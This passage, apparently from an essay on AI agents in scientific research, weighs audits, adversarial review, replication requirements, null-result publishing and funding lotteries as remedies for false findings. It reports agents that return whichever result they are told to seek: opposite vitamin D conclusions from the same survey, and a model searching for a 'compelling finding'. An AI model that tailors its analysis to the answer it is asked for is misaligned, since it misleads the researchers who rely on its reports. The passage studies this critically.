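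The three audits used published data, where the truth is unknown, so they don't show how well an audit separates true findings from false ones. To include an audit in the formula, researchers would have to measure how often real and non-existent effects pass it. For example, if 80% of true findings and 40% of false ones passed, the false share of the steered weak field's surviving findings would fall from 66% to 49%. Researchers could measure the actual rates by running the audit on datasets with shuffled treatments and on others with planted effects.

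### Filters and flags

Hullman distinguishes integrity filtering, which looks for basic signs that a paper is what it claims to be, from epistemic filtering, which uses signs such as robustness to rank or reject papers. Hullman objects to using AI checks for epistemic filtering, arguing that decades of research on science have not produced a set of signs that reliably identifies good work.

The objection applies to audits that report a percentage. The analyses in a multiverse aren't a random sample from a defined population, so support from 80% of them doesn't mean an 80% chance that the claim is true. Adding 50 near-copies of one analysis would change the percentage without adding evidence. Experts also disagree about which analyses to include. Support for the management paper, for example, changed from zero to 38% depending on the model used, so a journal that rejected papers below 20%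 would have reached opposite decisions.

Hullman also expects authors to put their effort into whatever the filter measures. They could neglect things that are harder to detect, such as a stronger theory or a better choice of what to estimate.

The usual reply is that an audit can direct expert attention and leave the decision to people. Liu and colleagues propose this for their flags, and Gao and Xiao describe their system as support for human experts. The cancer-registry results partly support this reply, because the experts set aside nine flags that an automatic filter would have counted against the papers. But they had to review ten cases to find one that might matter. Nobody knows how many problems were in the findings that the agents didn't flag.

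Hullman doesn't think human oversight solves the problem, because flags still influence what reviewers look at and what authors try to avoid. Hullman proposes instead that developers state what each signal is supposed to show, under which assumptions, and how it should affect a particular decision, as well as how reviewers might misread it and how authors might adapt. A journal could, for instance, use an audit only to find choices that reverse the conclusion and aren't discussed in the paper, and then ask the author to defend them. That seems a sensible limit given how often the two models disagreed.

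*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* recommends using agents more aggressively. Authors would have to show their best attempts to refute each claim, and reviewers could run agents to try to refute it too. But the paper's own demonstration suggests that adversarial review could discard real effects along with false ones, because an agent told to look for a null result can apparently find one. Two agents analysed the same American health survey, one looking for a link between vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression and the other looking for no link. The first found a small association (p = 0.0006), and the second found no significant association (p = 0.855). Both used defensible methods. It would be safer to have an agent list possible objections without knowing which answer the reviewer wants.

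### Requiring independent replications

A replication with new data can catch errors that come from a lucky sample, which no reanalysis can. Pollanen considers a field that accepts a claim only if k independent, preregistered studies all find it. Each study multiplies the odds that the claim is true by its leverage, power divided by α, so k studies multiply the odds by the leverage to the power k. The number of studies needed is

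k = log(required leverage) / log(leverage of one study)

rounded up. For 95% of accepted claims to be true at a prior of 0.10, the required leverage is 171. An unsteered study in the weak field has a leverage of 7, so it takes three studies. With power of 0.80, the leverage is 16 and two are enough. Power matters even more for what the field would miss. Only 4% of real effects would pass all three of the weaker studies, while 64% would pass both of the stronger ones.

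Requiring even one sound replication would lower the share of false findings more than any change in the table. If the steered weak field accepted only findings that replicated in an unsteered study with power of 0.35, the false share would fall from 66% to 22%. If the replication had power of 0.80, the false share would fall to 11%, and the field would keep about 45 of its 56 true findings.

These figures assume that the replications are free of steering and independent of one another. If every study in the sequence had the steered field's average error rates, reaching the 95% target would take four studies. If each study came from a procedure like GPT-6-Luna's search for a compelling finding in the employment data, with a leverage of about 1.02, it would take roughly 250. Studies that share methods or participants also add less evidence each. And a field that publishes only its successful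 sequences will have more false positives than the formula predicts.

Researchers lack the capacity to replicate every positive finding. In the earlier illustration, where AI raised the weak field's output, they could replicate only 7% of them. Audits may be most useful for choosing which findings to replicate. A flag would then only prompt a replication, so a finding flagged by mistake would be retested rather than rejected.

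### Publishing null results and changing rewards

Publishing more null results gives researchers a reason to stop searching, which accounts for the change from 66% to 59% in the table. It also gives later readers the evidence they need to reject a false claim. In the calculation based on Nissen and colleagues' model, publishing every null result reduced the share of false claims that a steered strong field accepted from 93% to under 1%. The table leaves out this second benefit because it counts only individual findings, so it understates the remedy's value.

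Journals can't produce the first benefit alone. If they accept null results but hiring committees count only striking results, a researcher with a cheap AI agent will still prefer trying another analysis to reporting a null result.

Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) examined this problem in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*. They simulated laboratories that still gained from publishing as much as possible, then changed how journals and funders treated them. Some simulations included what they call open-science improvements, which meant more publication of negative results and better peer review. Others included a modified lottery, in which funders choose at random among the proposals that meet a minimum standard of methodological rigour.

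The modified lottery reduced false discoveries and worked best when combined with the open-science improvements. Without funding that rewarded rigour, those improvements still reduced published false discoveries but were less likely to improve the methods laboratories used. When laboratories use AI, better screening alone would keep some steered papers out of journals but would not change laboratories' habits, such as asking for the most compelling finding.

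Funders can't observe a laboratory's rigour as easily as a modeller can in a simulation. They read proposals before any analysis, when a laboratory that plans to search looks much like one that doesn't. Funders could instead make entry to the lottery depend on things they can check, such as whether a laboratory's previous projects had registered plans and complete agent logs.
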